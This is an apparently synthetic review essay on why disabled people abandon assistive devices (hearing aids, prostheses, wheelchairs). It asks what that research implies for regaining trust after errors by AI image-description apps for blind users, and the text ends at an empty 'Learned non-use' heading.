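# What research on abandoned assistive devices shows about regaining trust after AI errors

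## What abandonment, trust and reliance mean

Assistive technology is the equipment, software and services that help disabled people do things. Examples include hearing aids, wheelchairs, artificial limbs and screen readers. Many people who get such a device later stop using it. Rehabilitation researchers call this abandonment and have studied its causes, including device failure, since the 1980s. Over roughly the same period, engineers and psychologists have studied how people come to trust automatic systems and how that trust changes when the systems go wrong. Both lines of research apply to AI tools that describe images to blind people.

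One such tool is Be My AI, a feature of the phone app Be My Eyes. The user takes a photo, hears a description and can then ask questions about it. *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 blind people who used it in their daily lives for ten days. One woman photographed a bag of salad and asked for the expiry date, and the app returned "February 2024". She knew the salad could not be that old, so the mistake did no harm. But at every label, she still has to decide whether to ask the app, ask a sighted person or do without knowing.

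Other errors in the same study were harder to catch. The app told a man that a dog bed in a supermarket was priced at $699.90. He found this odd and asked whether the tag really read $69.99. The app then gave the correct price, but the researchers could not tell whether it had reprocessed the photo or just repeated the price he suggested. A few participants accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing-machine knobs, which they had no easy way to check. These cases differ in how much time, effort, money or dependence on others it takes to learn whether an output is right. A sighted person can check a label at a glance. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) states, in a summary of earlier research, that blind users cannot independently confirm whether an AI description is accurate.

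Whether a general AI model counts as assistive technology depends on the definition. The World Health Organization's *Assistive technology* (2024) defines the term broadly, covering products such as white canes and speech recognition software as well as the systems and services around them. But WHO's *Improving access to Assistive Technology* also defines these products by their primary purpose, which is to maintain or improve a person's functioning and independence, and a chatbot made for everybody does not obviously have that purpose. US federal law defines an assistive device by its use. The statute, published on govinfo, covers any item, "whether acquired commercially, modified, or customized", that is used to increase, maintain or improve what a disabled person can do. By that definition, ChatGPT is an assistive device whenever a blind person uses it to read mail. One participant in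 the Be My AI study listed ChatGPT among her assistive tools.

### Abandonment and non-use

Abandonment means stopping the use of a device one had begun to use, whatever the reason. Non-use is broader and includes devices that were never used, such as a hearing aid left in its box. Researchers do not always distinguish the two. *From abandonment to adoption* (Barak Ventura, Hamilton-Fletcher and Rizzo, 2026), an article on tools for blind and low-vision people, counts any non-use as abandonment, and also counts replacing a device with one of a different type. This definition groups together people whose experiences differ in ways that matter for trust after errors. It includes people who never switched the device on, and so never saw it fail, as well as people who replaced it with a better one but may have trusted it until then.

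People commonly stop using a device because they have replaced it with another. Blind people used to buy dedicated colour detectors, which speak the colour of an object and so help in choosing clothes. Phone apps now do this, and the detectors have gone out of use even though nothing failed. Petrie, Carmien and Lewis (2018), in *Assistive Technology Abandonment*, call this "good" abandonment and treat it as outside their scope. The term also covers people who no longer need a device. Good abandonment can be excluded from an overall rate only if somebody asked each person why they stopped, so a headline figure such as the often-repeated "up to 78%" for hearing aids is not by itself a measure of failure.

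Regrettable abandonment can also happen without errors or breakdowns. A device can work as its maker intended and still lose its user because it hurts to wear, does not suit the tasks the person cares about, or takes too much trouble to adjust. Petrie and colleagues also stress changes in what the user needs, but a person who gives this reason could mean different things. Someone whose tremor eases on new medication may happily put away an adapted joystick, while someone whose eyesight worsens may put away a magnifier because it no longer helps. Both could truthfully answer "my needs changed", although only the second person has lost something.

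### Trust and reliance

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on pilots, drivers and plant operators, gives the standard account of trust in machines. Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. The agent can be a machine. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the system does or reports.

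Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance using a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. A blind person may believe that an app usually reads dates correctly (a belief), expect it to read the date on a yoghurt correctly (trust), decide to ask it (an intention), and then eat the yoghurt based on its answer (reliance). Trust may not lead to reliance if, for example, the person has no time or using the system would take more effort than it saves.

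Self-confidence also affects reliance. Lee and See report that operators who were sure of their own skill and doubtful of the system tended to take manual control, while unsure operators tended to leave the automation running. In one study of a car navigation aid, errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a city they knew than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. A blind person holding an unmarked tin is in a similar position to the driver in the unfamiliar city, because a doubtful answer may be the only one available.

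So trust and reliance can come apart, which gives four combinations:

- **Trust with reliance.** A woman in the Be My AI study went through ten rounds of questions to find the ranch dressing in her refrigerator, and did find it. "I knew that the app was correct," she said afterwards.
- **Neither trust nor reliance.** Two others in that study would not use the app to identify medication and turned to sighted people.
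- **Trust without reliance.** A man may be quite sure that his hearing aid works and leave it in a drawer because it is uncomfortable.
- **Reliance without trust.** In a small diary study, *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (2025), one participant used an image-description app while having "never fully trusted" it, partly as a matter of personal policy and partly because human descriptions had proved more accurate. That participant had agreed to use the app for research, so the example is a mild one. A starker one would be a wheelchair user whose chair has broken down twice and who gets into it every morning because there is no other way out of the house.

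In a record of use, the wheelchair user and the woman who found her dressing would both appear to be satisfied customers. The hearing-aid owner would be grouped with the people who refused to let an app read their medicine labels. Such a record doesn't show whether people trust a device, which is the main reason findings about abandonment do not translate directly into findings about trust.

Lee and See also describe how trust changes after a fault. When a failure is acute, meaning that it is repaired and the system works as well as before, trust falls and then recovers, though not immediately. When a failure is chronic, such as a software bug, trust keeps falling until people understand the fault and learn to work around it. A first-order differential equation fits this pattern, with a fault having its largest effect immediately and the rest fading exponentially. In the simplest case, if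 a fault lowers trust by D, the shortfall after time t is D·e^(−t/τ), where the time constant τ is larger for people who adjust slowly. A time-series model of this kind accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' reliance on the automation. The predictability of a fault mattered as much as its size, and a small fault with erratic results reduced trust more than a large, constant error did.

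A recovery curve of that sort depends on the person still watching the system. People seldom use a system they distrust, and if they do not use it, they learn little that could restore their trust. Lee and See mention experiments in which trust did not recover fully even after the automation became more reliable. They suggest one possible reason, which is that operators who had switched to manual control could not see the improvement. Similarly, a person who gives up an assistive device after a failure also gives up the experience through which trust might have returned, and may never learn of a later repair or software update.

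### When restored trust is worth having

Trust repair is anything someone does after an error to bring trust back, such as an apology, an explanation, a correction or a fix. It is good only where the system deserves the trust. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and link it to misuse. Their example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours because its crew did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. Trust that falls short of a system's capabilities is distrust, which leads to disuse. Lee and See cite paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits.

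Suppose an app reads a hundred labels and gets eighty right. A person who acts on every answer gets eighty good results and twenty bad ones, while a person who has abandoned the app gets neither. If an apology persuades the second person to act on every answer again, it has fully restored their trust, but they will also act on the twenty wrong answers. Appropriate reliance would mean acting only on the eighty correct ones. To do that, the user needs some way to tell correct answers from wrong ones, which no general level of trust can provide.

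Blind users often lack a way to check a tool's answers. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) cites earlier research in which blind users noticed only about half the errors of an object-detection tool. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) report a two-week diary study, run in late 2024, of an app built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The 20 participants rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5 on average, while 22.2% of its answers to their questions were wholly or partly wrong. These figures do not prove overtrust, since nobody can say what rating a 22% error rate deserves. In one diary entry, a man asked whether there was blue mould on his cheese, and the app answered that there was none, but a friend nearby saw the mould. Low trust ratings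 in the study typically followed errors that users discovered on the spot, by acting on the answer or asking a sighted person. Without the friend there, the man would probably have kept his misplaced trust in the app.

Lee and See recommend trust that is specific in two ways. "Functional specificity" means that trust varies with the part of the system, and "temporal specificity" means that it follows changes in performance over time. A user of an image-description app might do well to rely on it to describe the view from an aeroplane window but not to read the dose on a pill bottle. After an error, then, the best outcome may be that trust in one function stays low while trust in the rest recovers.

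Designers can help users draw such distinctions at two moments. An uncertainty signal comes with the output, before anyone knows whether it is correct, and indicates how likely it is to be wrong. Error disclosure means telling the user later that an output was wrong. An uncertainty signal is only as useful as its calibration, the match between stated confidence and the actual share of correct outputs. About nine in ten answers given with 90% confidence should be right. (Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and the system's abilities.) A confident error is a wrong output presented with high confidence or with no warning. The user then has only their own knowledge to go on, which was enough in the salad example.

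### What each kind of study can show

Surveys can establish how many people in a group have stopped using a device and what reasons they give, but they mostly ask afterwards. Petrie and colleagues complain that the only record of an abandonment is usually a narrative, sometimes written long after the event. They developed a phone app that questions users of wheelchairs, walkers and artificial legs at seven unpredictable moments a day, and a second app for reporting problems as they happen, but in 2018 they had only piloted the two. Interviews are better at recovering the order of events, and they uncover reasons that nobody thought to put on a questionnaire. But interview studies are small, and their samples often consist of people willing to talk about a device they still own.

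Only a trial that gives some people training or follow-up and compares them with people who did not get it can show that the support made the difference. In such trials, rehabilitation researchers mostly record use as the outcome. In laboratory experiments, researchers can plant the error themselves, so they know which outputs were wrong and can measure trust and reliance separately, before and after the error. But the sessions tend to be short and the stakes small, and a participant who dislikes the system can go home and forget it, unlike a person who depends on a device. Lee and See advise care in applying laboratory results to working life, because some of the judgments behind trust develop through long experience and dealings with other people.

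Records of everyday use have the opposite strengths. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. When users were responding to something checkable, 28.7% of their replies asked for support or disputed the answer. The researchers label the other replies "accepting", which means only that the user went on without visible objection. Some may have looked the matter up elsewhere or quietly disbelieved the answer. Because the data include only answers that received a reply, they omit any bad answer after which the user closed the chat and never returned, so this method misses abandonment at the moment of failure.

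There is even less evidence on AI tools. Barak Ventura and colleagues describe most claims about the abandonment of AI-based assistive tools as hypotheses not yet tested directly, and they call for long-term studies and analysis of usage logs. Their suggested measures include continued use after 30, 90 and 365 days, the frequency and severity of errors, satisfaction, and quality of life, but not trust. This is typical of the field, where researchers often measure use, seldom measure trust, and hardly ever measure recovery after a known failure. To measure recovery, they would need to measure trust before a failure that both they and the user know about, then measure trust and reliance for long enough afterwards to see whether either returns.

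## Surveys of people who stopped using their devices

Most of what researchers know about abandonment comes from asking people which devices they own and whether they still use them. Writers on the subject still cite Phillips and Zhao's *Predictors of Assistive Technology Abandonment* (1993), which surveyed 227 adults with various disabilities about how they had chosen and obtained their devices, how well the devices performed and which ones they still used. The respondents had completely abandoned 29.3% of the devices.

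This is a share of devices, so it does not mean that three in ten disabled people had given up assistive technology. Someone who owns a wheelchair, a cane and a bath seat, and has given up only the cane, adds one abandoned device and two devices still in use to the count.

People were more likely to have abandoned a device if nobody had considered their opinion in choosing it, if it had been easy to get, if it performed poorly, or if their needs or priorities had changed. Changed needs had the strongest association with abandonment, according to Petrie and colleagues. The association with easy procurement may be because a person who has to argue with a funder for months has time to work out whether the device is worth having, while nobody may have thought very hard about a device that was easy to get.

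Poor performance is the only one of these factors that concerns how well the device works, and it covers different experiences. A wheelchair performs poorly if its brakes fail on a slope, but also if it works as designed and cannot get over the kerb outside its owner's house. The owner whose brakes failed was wrong to trust the chair, but the owner stuck at the kerb may never have expected it to get over, and in that case has no trust to regain.

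Nonuse attributed to changed needs can also have several causes. *Nonuse and Nonpurchase of Assistive Devices After Stroke* (2026) describes interviews with ten stroke survivors. Nine had used a standing frame or support in hospital, but none of them used one after going home. Some had recovered enough not to need it, and some thought it too bulky and expensive for a house, but one person still needed a frame and could not get one.

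Phillips and Zhao also found that abandonment was most common during the first year and again after five years of use. The two peaks may well have different causes. Someone who stops in the first few months has had little time to form a settled view of the device, and an early failure can start a habit of doing without it, known as learned non-use. After five years, the owner knows the device well and might stop using it because the motor has worn out, their condition has worsened or they have found a better replacement.

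Later work also reports abandonment rates of around 30%. *The use of evidence-based guidance to enable reliable and accurate measurements* (2017), a paper on equipment for older people with limited mobility, gives the commonly reported rate as up to 30% one year after delivery. Barak Ventura and colleagues cite research from the 1980s and 1990s that found rates of 17% to 50% for optical aids. They also cite a 2018 study of a low-vision clinic whose patients had given up 17% of their magnifiers, filters and similar devices after three months.

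Phillips and Zhao's respondents gave up mobility aids more often than other kinds of device, and a small survey of American students suggests the same. Riemer-Reiss and Wacker (1999), in *Assistive Technology Use and Abandonment among College Students with Disabilities*, interviewed 53 students, who had given up a total of 51 devices. Sixteen were mobility aids, including six wheelchairs, and none were hearing devices. But only four of the students used a hearing device, and only 20% of those invited took part, so the survey provides almost no evidence about hearing aids.

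### Hearing aids, and what counts as not using them

Researchers have measured non-use of hearing aids many times, and the results vary widely. *Factors Impacting the Use or Rejection of Hearing Aids* (Marcos-Alonso, Almeida-Ayerve and colleagues, 2023) pooled 21 studies of 12,696 people with an average age of 72. It counted as users anyone who wore their aids, however briefly, and as non-users those who had returned their aids or kept them without wearing them. On average, 38% were non-users. The paper's discussion, however, puts the usual rate of rejection at 20% to 30%, or 40% if it includes people who wear their aids for only a few hours a day.

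Rates of non-use varied very widely around the average of 38%. The 95% confidence interval, 29% to 47%, describes only the uncertainty of that average. The underlying rates had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points between studies. If they follow a roughly normal distribution, about a third of comparable groups would have non-use below 17% or above 59%. Chance accounts for less than 1% of the variation between the studies, so nearly all of it must come from differences in the people, the aids, the services or how researchers counted non-use.

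*Results of hearing aids use dispensed by a publicly-funded health service* (Iwahashi, Jardim and Bento, 2015) lists rates of hearing aid non-use from earlier studies: 3% in Australia, 12.4% in the United States, 25% in Finland and 57% in Britain. The British researchers had traced people who received their aids 8 to 16 years earlier, after a screening questionnaire was sent to everyone of a certain age at four general practices. Many of those people may not have been looking for help with their hearing, so their rate of non-use is a poor guide to non-use among people who recently went to a clinic because they had trouble following conversations.

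Some of the spread in reported non-use comes from how studies define it. Suppose 20% of a group never wear their hearing aids, 30% wear them sometimes and 50% wear them every day. A researcher who counts only the people who never wear them will report 20% non-use, while one who counts everyone short of daily use will report 50%. In *A Systematic Review of Studies Measuring and Reporting Hearing Aid Usage*, Perez and Edmonds examined how studies since 1999 had measured use.

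For *Effects of auditory and socio-demographic variables on discontinuation of hearing aid use* (2019), Fuentes-López, Fuente and colleagues visited 355 people aged 65 to 85 who had received a hearing aid from a public hospital in Santiago, Chile. Of these, 21.7% never wore it, 6.8% almost never did, and 15.8% wore it one to four days a week. The rate of non-use is therefore 21.7% if it counts only people who never wore the aid, 28.5% if it also counts those who almost never did, and 44.3% if it counts all three groups.

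People who wear their hearing aids only some of the time may be the most interesting group for a study of trust. Someone who wears an aid at home but takes it out in restaurants has perhaps learned where it helps and where it doesn't, which is close to what Lee and See recommend. A survey with a strict definition of abandonment would count that person with the daily wearers, while one with a loose definition would count them with people who never wear their aids.

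The rate also depends on how long a study follows people. In the Chilean group, 21.7% had stopped by the time of the visit, which took place at most 30 months after they got the aid and, for some, little more than a year after. Adjusting for these differences, Fuentes-López and colleagues estimated that 15% stop within 12 months and 27% within 24, most often in the first five or six months. They compare this with a South Korean study that followed people for 4.9 years on average and found that 31.9% had stopped. The Korean owners gave up their aids most often in the first year and then around the fourth and fifth, much like Phillips and Zhao's respondents.

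Abandonment rates are also uncertain because some people never respond. Iwahashi and colleagues selected 376 people who had received two hearing aids from a Brazilian public service a year earlier, but only 200 came to be assessed. Of those, 26 (13%) wore neither aid. If all 176 missing people had also stopped, the rate would be 54%, and if all of them were still wearing their aids, it would be 7%. The true rate is presumably somewhere in between, but Iwahashi and colleagues suspect that the absentees were less attached to their aids, and a few are known to have returned them.

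### The 78% figure

The claim that up to 78% of people give up their hearing aids is often repeated. Petrie and colleagues cite two works from the 1990s for it, a conference paper by Martin and McCormack (1999) and the 1996 edition of Marcia Scherer's book *Living in the State of Stuck*. Jiménez-Arberas and Díez repeat the claim in *Psychosocial Impact of Assistive Devices and Other Technologies* (2021), as do Barak Ventura and colleagues (2026), who call it "contemporary" while citing the 2005 edition of Scherer's book. None of the three articles mentions how many people the original researchers asked, in what country, how long after the fitting, or what they counted as abandonment.

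The figure of up to 78% is of very little use as a description of hearing aids today. It covers aids that people owned in the 1990s or before. It is also the top of a range, and twice the average that Marcos-Alonso and colleagues found. Some group could well have had a rate that high, since 78% is a little under two standard deviations above that average, but it is not a rate to expect from an ordinary group of hearing-aid owners. Jiménez-Arberas and Díez followed 137 users in Spain for a year, and 25 of them (18%) stopped.

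Jiménez-Arberas and Díez also cite a World Health Organization report that 77% of Europeans who would benefit from a hearing aid do not use one. That figure includes people who never obtained an aid, so it mostly reflects access, cost and reluctance to start, and cannot be used as modern confirmation of the 78%.

### Reasons for giving up hearing aids

Device failure ranks fairly low among the reasons people give for not wearing a hearing aid. In the 21 studies that Marcos-Alonso and colleagues reviewed, the most common reasons were lack of perceived benefit and discomfort. They sorted the reasons into eight groups, including stigma, low income and lack of family support, but had no group for aids that break. The table compares three studies that published percentages. The third, *Association between the home-to-healthcare center distance and hearing aid abandonment* (2024), covers 455 older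 people, about 18% of whom had given up their aids.

| Reason for not wearing an aid | Fuentes-López and colleagues (77 people, several answers allowed) | Iwahashi and colleagues (47 people, one answer each) | *Association between the home-to-healthcare center distance and hearing aid abandonment* (81 people, several answers allowed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise or uncomfortable sound | 18.2% | 25.5% | 42.5% |
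| Little or no benefit | 18.2% | 12.8% | 26.3% |
| Difficulty handling the aid | 15.6% | 14.9% | 23.8% |
| Poor fit or comfort | 15.6% | 6.4% | 25.0% |
| Faulty aid | not on the list | 10.7% | not on the list |

The last row is a reason to treat the whole ranking with caution. Fuentes-López and colleagues used a fixed list of reasons that did not include a faulty aid. Of the people who had stopped using their aids, 53.2% chose "other reasons", and some of them described aids that had malfunctioned. The published percentages therefore don't show how common faults were in that group.

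Iwahashi and colleagues recorded faults, but their 10.7% is only five of the 47 people who gave a reason. Of those 47, 21 still wore one of their two aids, so not all of them had given up hearing aids altogether. Each person could name only one main reason, so someone whose aid whistled, hurt and then broke had to choose. The researchers also inspected the aids of all 200 people who came, and 14 people needed a repair. Since only five complained of a fault, at least nine of the 14 either kept wearing a faulty aid or had stopped for some other reason. Some people did keep using faulty aids or aids with flat batteries, and many did not know that hearing aids need adjustment and maintenance.

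Surveys of abandonment count a person who wears a dead hearing aid as a satisfied user, even though the device has failed, perhaps without the person noticing. Fuentes-López and colleagues suspect that people in Chile stopped using their hearing aids because the aids had malfunctioned and the users did not know that the health service would replace them for free. Both groups lacked information about the fault and what to do about it, but the surveys record only the second group as having abandoned their devices.

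Noise is a more common complaint than breakdown, but the distinction is less clear to the person wearing the aid. An aid that amplifies every plate in a café is in working order, but an owner who wanted to follow a conversation and could not may reasonably feel that it failed. Errors by AI tools are more like this than like a flat battery. When an image-description app misreads a price, nothing has broken, and there is usually nothing for a technician to repair. So the low ranking of faulty aids is not evidence that wrong outputs would matter little to people using an AI tool.

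### Failure in more complex devices

Artificial arms allow a better test of how much failure matters, because simple and complicated models do roughly the same job. A body-powered arm has a harness and cable that open or close a hook or hand when the wearer moves a shoulder. In a myoelectric arm, electrodes pick up signals from the remaining muscles, and a battery-powered motor moves the hand. Hybrid arms combine the two, typically with a cable-driven elbow and an electric hand.

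*A national study of Veterans with major upper limb amputation* (Resnik, Ekerholm and colleagues, 2019) reports telephone interviews with 808 US veterans, 776 of whom had lost one arm. Those who had ever stopped using a prosthesis could give any number of reasons. Among veterans missing one arm, 50.0% of those who had given up a myoelectric device called it broken or unreliable, compared with 38.0% for hybrids and 30.1% for body-powered devices. The most common reasons across all types were lack of function, too much fuss, poor fit or comfort, and weight.

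This order is what one would expect from the engineering. In *Upper limb prostheses*, a review of hand, wrist and elbow devices, Fricano, Viva and colleagues (2026) explain that sweat, muscle fatigue or a small shift of the electrodes can disturb the muscle signal that controls a myoelectric arm. Myoelectric arms also need repair more often than body-powered ones. The cable of a body-powered arm passes some of the force back to the wearer, who can feel how firmly the hook is gripping. The wearer of a myoelectric hand doesn't get this feedback and has to watch a cup to be sure that it isn't slipping.

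"Broken or unreliable" combines two complaints that affect trust differently. A hand that stops moving fails once and a technician can fix it, but one that occasionally opens by itself may never be safe to use with hot coffee. According to Lee and See, unpredictable faults like this do the most damage to trust for their size, but the veterans' answers don't show how many of them had this problem.

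People don't seem to give up myoelectric arms more often than simpler ones. Fricano and colleagues report average rejection rates from Biddiss and Chau's (2007) review of 25 years of studies. Among adults, the rate was 26% for body-powered arms and 23% for electric ones, and among children it was 45% and 35%. Resnik and colleagues cite other results with the same order, in which people had rejected 39% of myoelectric hands, 50% of body-powered hooks and 53% of passive hands. Passive hands had the highest rejection rate in those results even though they have the least to go wrong, with no motor or cable.

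The two findings are compatible. The 50.0% is a share of the people who gave up a myoelectric arm, not of everyone who owned one. People may keep a device that fails often if it does enough for them when it works. Nobody assigned the arms at random, so people who get an electric arm may differ from other users in their injuries, their training or how much they wanted one. Still, the comparison is evidence against the idea that reliability alone decides whether people keep a device. The surveys support the view that failure is one of several causes, and that people who give up complicated devices cite it more often.

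Veterans who still wore a prosthesis rated its reliability at 3.9 out of 5 on average, and reported that it sometimes moved in ways they had not intended. They had evidently accepted some error. The published results don't show whether they trusted the arm less for certain tasks.

The same survey offers weak evidence about recovery. Half of the veterans with one missing arm had at some time stopped using a prosthesis, but 60% were using one when interviewed, so more than a hundred people must have been in both groups. They might have gone back to the same arm after a repair, changed to another type, or only stopped using a spare, since over a third of current users had two or more. Anyone who changed from an unreliable electric arm to a hook regained the use of a hand without regaining trust in the electric arm, and for many of them that was probably the better outcome.

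How much a person depends on a device also affects whether they keep using it. Among the 32 veterans who had lost both arms, 91% used a prosthesis on at least one side, although the 11 who had ever given one up named broken or unreliable devices among their most common reasons. Someone with a sound hand can do most things with it after a prosthesis fails, so a person who has lost both has far more reason to get the device fixed or replaced. Eleven people are too few to prove this, but the results are consistent with people relying on devices they don't trust.

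Newer technology has not obviously reduced abandonment. Resnik and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 22% of veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan had rejected their prostheses, compared with 30% of Vietnam veterans. The younger group owned more myoelectric arms, but the gap may also reflect the extra decades Vietnam veterans had had in which to give up their prostheses. In their own survey, Resnik and colleagues found a 60% rate of use, lower than the 72% and 76% found in earlier studies, though those studies covered only combat veterans.

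Devices that run on software can also get worse after working well for years. In *Employment-Related Assistive Technology Needs in Autistic Adults* (2025), the reasons for stopping included poor usability, discomfort and updates that made a product less accessible. One person had stopped because the technology became cumbersome and "the updates made it less user-friendly for my needs". No part had failed, and the maker presumably saw the change as an improvement, but the user had not chosen it and could no longer rely on what they had learned about the product. Phillips and Zhao could hardly have asked about software updates in 1993, and the standard lists of reasons for giving up a hearing aid still don't include them.

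### Memory and the order of events

All of these reasons rely on people's memories. The veterans had lost their arms an average of 31 years before the interview, so some of them were explaining why they had put away a device in the 1980s or earlier. Fuentes-López and colleagues asked about a period of at most 30 months and still worried about memory, so their interviewers used birthdays, Christmas and the national holiday to help people work out when they had stopped.

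People may also give overly favorable answers. Iwahashi and colleagues noticed that many patients were grateful for free care and rated their hearing aids higher than the facts warranted. Barak Ventura and colleagues point out that insurers may see an abandoned device as a wasted investment and refuse to pay for the next one. People who know this may say they still use the old device to avoid losing coverage for a new one.

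Even an accurate list of reasons would not show the order in which they arose. Suppose a veteran reports that his myoelectric arm was heavy, too much fuss and broken. Two different histories could produce those answers. He may have worn the arm every day until it broke, then given up because waiting weeks for a repair was too much fuss. Or he may have stopped wearing it because of its weight, and when it later broke in a cupboard, seen no point in having it repaired. A prompt repair might have kept him as a user in the first case but would have made no difference in the second.

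In the Chilean study's strongest statistical result, people who were very dissatisfied with their hearing aid were about 21 times as likely to stop using it, at any given time after fitting, as those who were very satisfied. Some of this association may exist because stopping led to dissatisfaction, rather than the reverse. Fuentes-López and colleagues asked about satisfaction at the home visit, when the people who had stopped had already done so. Someone who has not worn an aid for a year is unlikely to call themselves very satisfied with it, whatever made them stop.

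Asking people before they stop avoids this. Jiménez-Arberas and Díez gave hearing-aid users a 26-item questionnaire about how the device affected their sense of competence, willingness to take part in things and self-esteem. A year later, they found out who had stopped using their aids. Those people had given lower scores at the start, and the link was strongest for self-esteem, with a correlation of −0.63. The low scores came first, so they are a more plausible cause, although a third factor, such as a poorly adjusted aid, could have produced both.

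The questionnaire did not measure trust, and at follow-up the researchers asked only whether people still used the device. The published results do not show whether any aids broke down during that year. They therefore cannot be used to distinguish owners who lost confidence after a breakdown from those who had never thought much of the aid, or to identify those who had a broken aid repaired and kept wearing it. Researchers who interviewed people about particular failures, including wheelchair breakdowns, came closer to recording what happened after a device failed.

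## Interviews and field studies of what users do when a device fails

### Wheelchairs that break and stay in use

Wheelchairs often break down yet stay in use, which suggests that failure doesn't usually make people give up a device. *Older Wheelchair Users Recommend Age-Friendly Design Improvements to a Wheelchair Maintenance App* (Boccardi, Wu and colleagues, 2022) cites surveys from the past two decades in which roughly 45% to 88% of wheelchair users had a part fail within six months. About a third of breakdowns lead to harm such as an injury, pain or a hospital stay.

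The 88% comes from Henderson, Boninger and colleagues, who questioned 60 people at the 2017 National Veterans Wheelchair Games. Those who travelled further each week needed more repairs, so people at a sports event probably have more breakdowns than most users. In a larger survey of 591 people with spinal cord injuries, Toro, Worobey and colleagues found that 377 (63.8%) had needed a repair in the past six months. Of those 377, 104 had suffered an adverse consequence, including 69 who were stranded.

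Repairs can also be slow. *Wheelchair Repairs* (Worobey, Canter and colleagues, 2025) found a median wait of 14 days among 301 people who had needed a repair. But that median can only cover finished repairs, and 14% of the people had not had any of theirs completed. *Community-based wheelchair caster failures call for improvements in quality* (Mhatre, Pearlman and colleagues, 2021) cites a Veterans Health Administration audit in which about 40% of repairs took more than a month. One repair to a caster, the small swivelling front wheel, took 210 days. According to Mother Jones' *Wheelchair Users Are Finally Winning the Right to Repair* (2025), 40% of users in a 2022 survey by the consumer group PIRG had waited seven weeks or longer. A Boston advocate in GBH News' *Mass. wheelchair users wait months for simple repairs* (2026) calls long waits "the norm", which fits the audit and the PIRG survey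 better than it does the 14-day median.

The surveys by Toro and Henderson and their colleagues cannot show how many people gave up their wheelchairs after a breakdown, because both recruited only people who used one for about 40 hours a week or more. Still, breakdowns this common cannot usually end in abandonment. If half of the people who needed a repair gave up the chair instead, then at the repair rate Toro and colleagues found, about a third of users would drop out every six months, and only 2% would be left after five years. In fact, people with spinal cord injuries often use wheelchairs for decades, and those who cannot walk have little choice. The most common consequences that Worobey and colleagues recorded were having to use a backup chair and being stuck at home.

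*The Relationship Between Social Participation And Wheelchair Breakdowns* found no significant link between the two among 178 users. That might mean people find ways to carry on with their lives, but a general questionnaire about social life could also miss a week spent at home because of a breakdown three months earlier.

People can keep using a wheelchair or scooter that they don't fully trust. Boccardi and colleagues interviewed 12 wheelchair and scooter users with an average age of 74, mainly to test a maintenance app. Ten had experienced failures and repairs, and six had suffered consequences, yet all 12 said they liked their device. Two knew that their brakes might slip and had become more cautious and fearful when standing up.

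Even people who depend on a wheelchair may stop using it if nobody can repair it. In *A Goal-Directed Program for Wheelchair Use for Children and Young People*, a study from Uganda, 10 of 23 participants with cerebral palsy had stopped using their wheelchairs, four of them because the chair was broken. Families lacked money, spare parts or somebody to do repairs. Some participants kept using damaged chairs. The researchers inspected 21 chairs and found that 13 needed repair, so at least three of those must still have been in use. A Kenyan woman in *Perspectives of basic wheelchair users on improving their access to wheelchair services* said that thorns punctured her tyres and people kept pushing her in the same chair while the rims gave way, so she went through one chair after another.

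### Whether an artificial hand does what its wearer expects

Wearing an artificial arm is usually more of a choice than using a wheelchair, at least for someone who has one sound hand. For *Experience of adults with upper-limb difference and their views on sensory feedback*, Jabban, Metcalfe and colleagues (2022) surveyed 37 adults online and analysed interviews with 15. They wanted to know what people would expect from sensory feedback, a signal such as a vibration on the remaining part of the arm that tells the wearer what the hand is doing. The first theme from the interviews was "Will I be able to trust the prosthesis?"

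The most common error was dropping or crushing objects, which 37.5% of the survey participants reported. (37.5% of 37 people is not a whole number, so the percentage presumably covers only those to whom the question applied.) Some people worried about holding a baby or shaking hands. Participants often said they would rather have a more reliable hand than one with more functions.

One man, whom the researchers call Kevin, gave unreliability as one of his reasons for not wearing his prosthesis all the time. He imagined a hand that was 90% or 95% reliable and said, "I always like have to second guess". If he picks up 40 things in a day and the hand fails 5% of the time, it will drop about two of them, but he has to watch it all 40 times because he doesn't know which ones it will drop. A small error rate can make a device tiring to use even on a day when nothing goes wrong.

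Of those who had tried a prosthesis, 74% relied on looking at it, feeling its vibrations through the socket or listening to its motors to check what it was doing, as did 86% of current users. This takes less effort than finding a sighted person to read a label, but it takes up attention and is sometimes awkward. One participant pointed out that people look at each other's faces when they shake hands. The participants hoped that feedback would let them stop watching the prosthesis, though they recognized that the sensors could also fail.

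These were mostly expectations about a technology the participants did not have. In *Neuromusculoskeletal Arm Prostheses*, Middleton and Ortiz-Catalan (2020) report interviews with three Swedish men who had lived with such a system. Each had lost an arm above the elbow and had a prosthesis anchored to the bone, with electrodes implanted in his muscles and nerves. All three had earlier used prostheses with electrodes on the skin, which electrical interference could disturb. One recalled that he might drop things when he walked past a stove.

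The men said that better control had made them trust the arm. One would now carry a glass of wine in it, which he would never have done before. They also used the arm for longer each day and for more tasks, including cooking and shovelling snow. The feedback helped less than Jabban's participants might have hoped. It made one man more confident when gripping a phone or a glass, but the other two saw little benefit and still watched the hand. One of those two said he could already see when he was holding something and would rather feel when he was losing his grip. Being warned before an error would spare him from watching every successful grip.

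Trust also changed how one man interpreted faults. When his old prosthetic hand opened by itself, he accepted it as a limitation of skin electrodes. When the new one did, he blamed a malfunction in the hand or the software and asked the engineers to correct it. So users who trust a device more may complain about it more, because errors they used to consider normal now surprise them. It probably helped that he had an engineering team to call. A wheelchair user who has already waited two months for a part has less reason to expect that the next fault will be fixed.

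Three men who had surgery to get these arms cannot represent prosthesis users in general, and they were comparing the new arm with memories of the old one. The comparison is still useful because all three had already had bone-anchored arms with skin electrodes, so the more comfortable attachment alone cannot be the change they credited with restoring their confidence. But that change was in the technology, and no apology or explanation from the maker would have stopped the old arm from reacting to a stove.

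### Learned non-use

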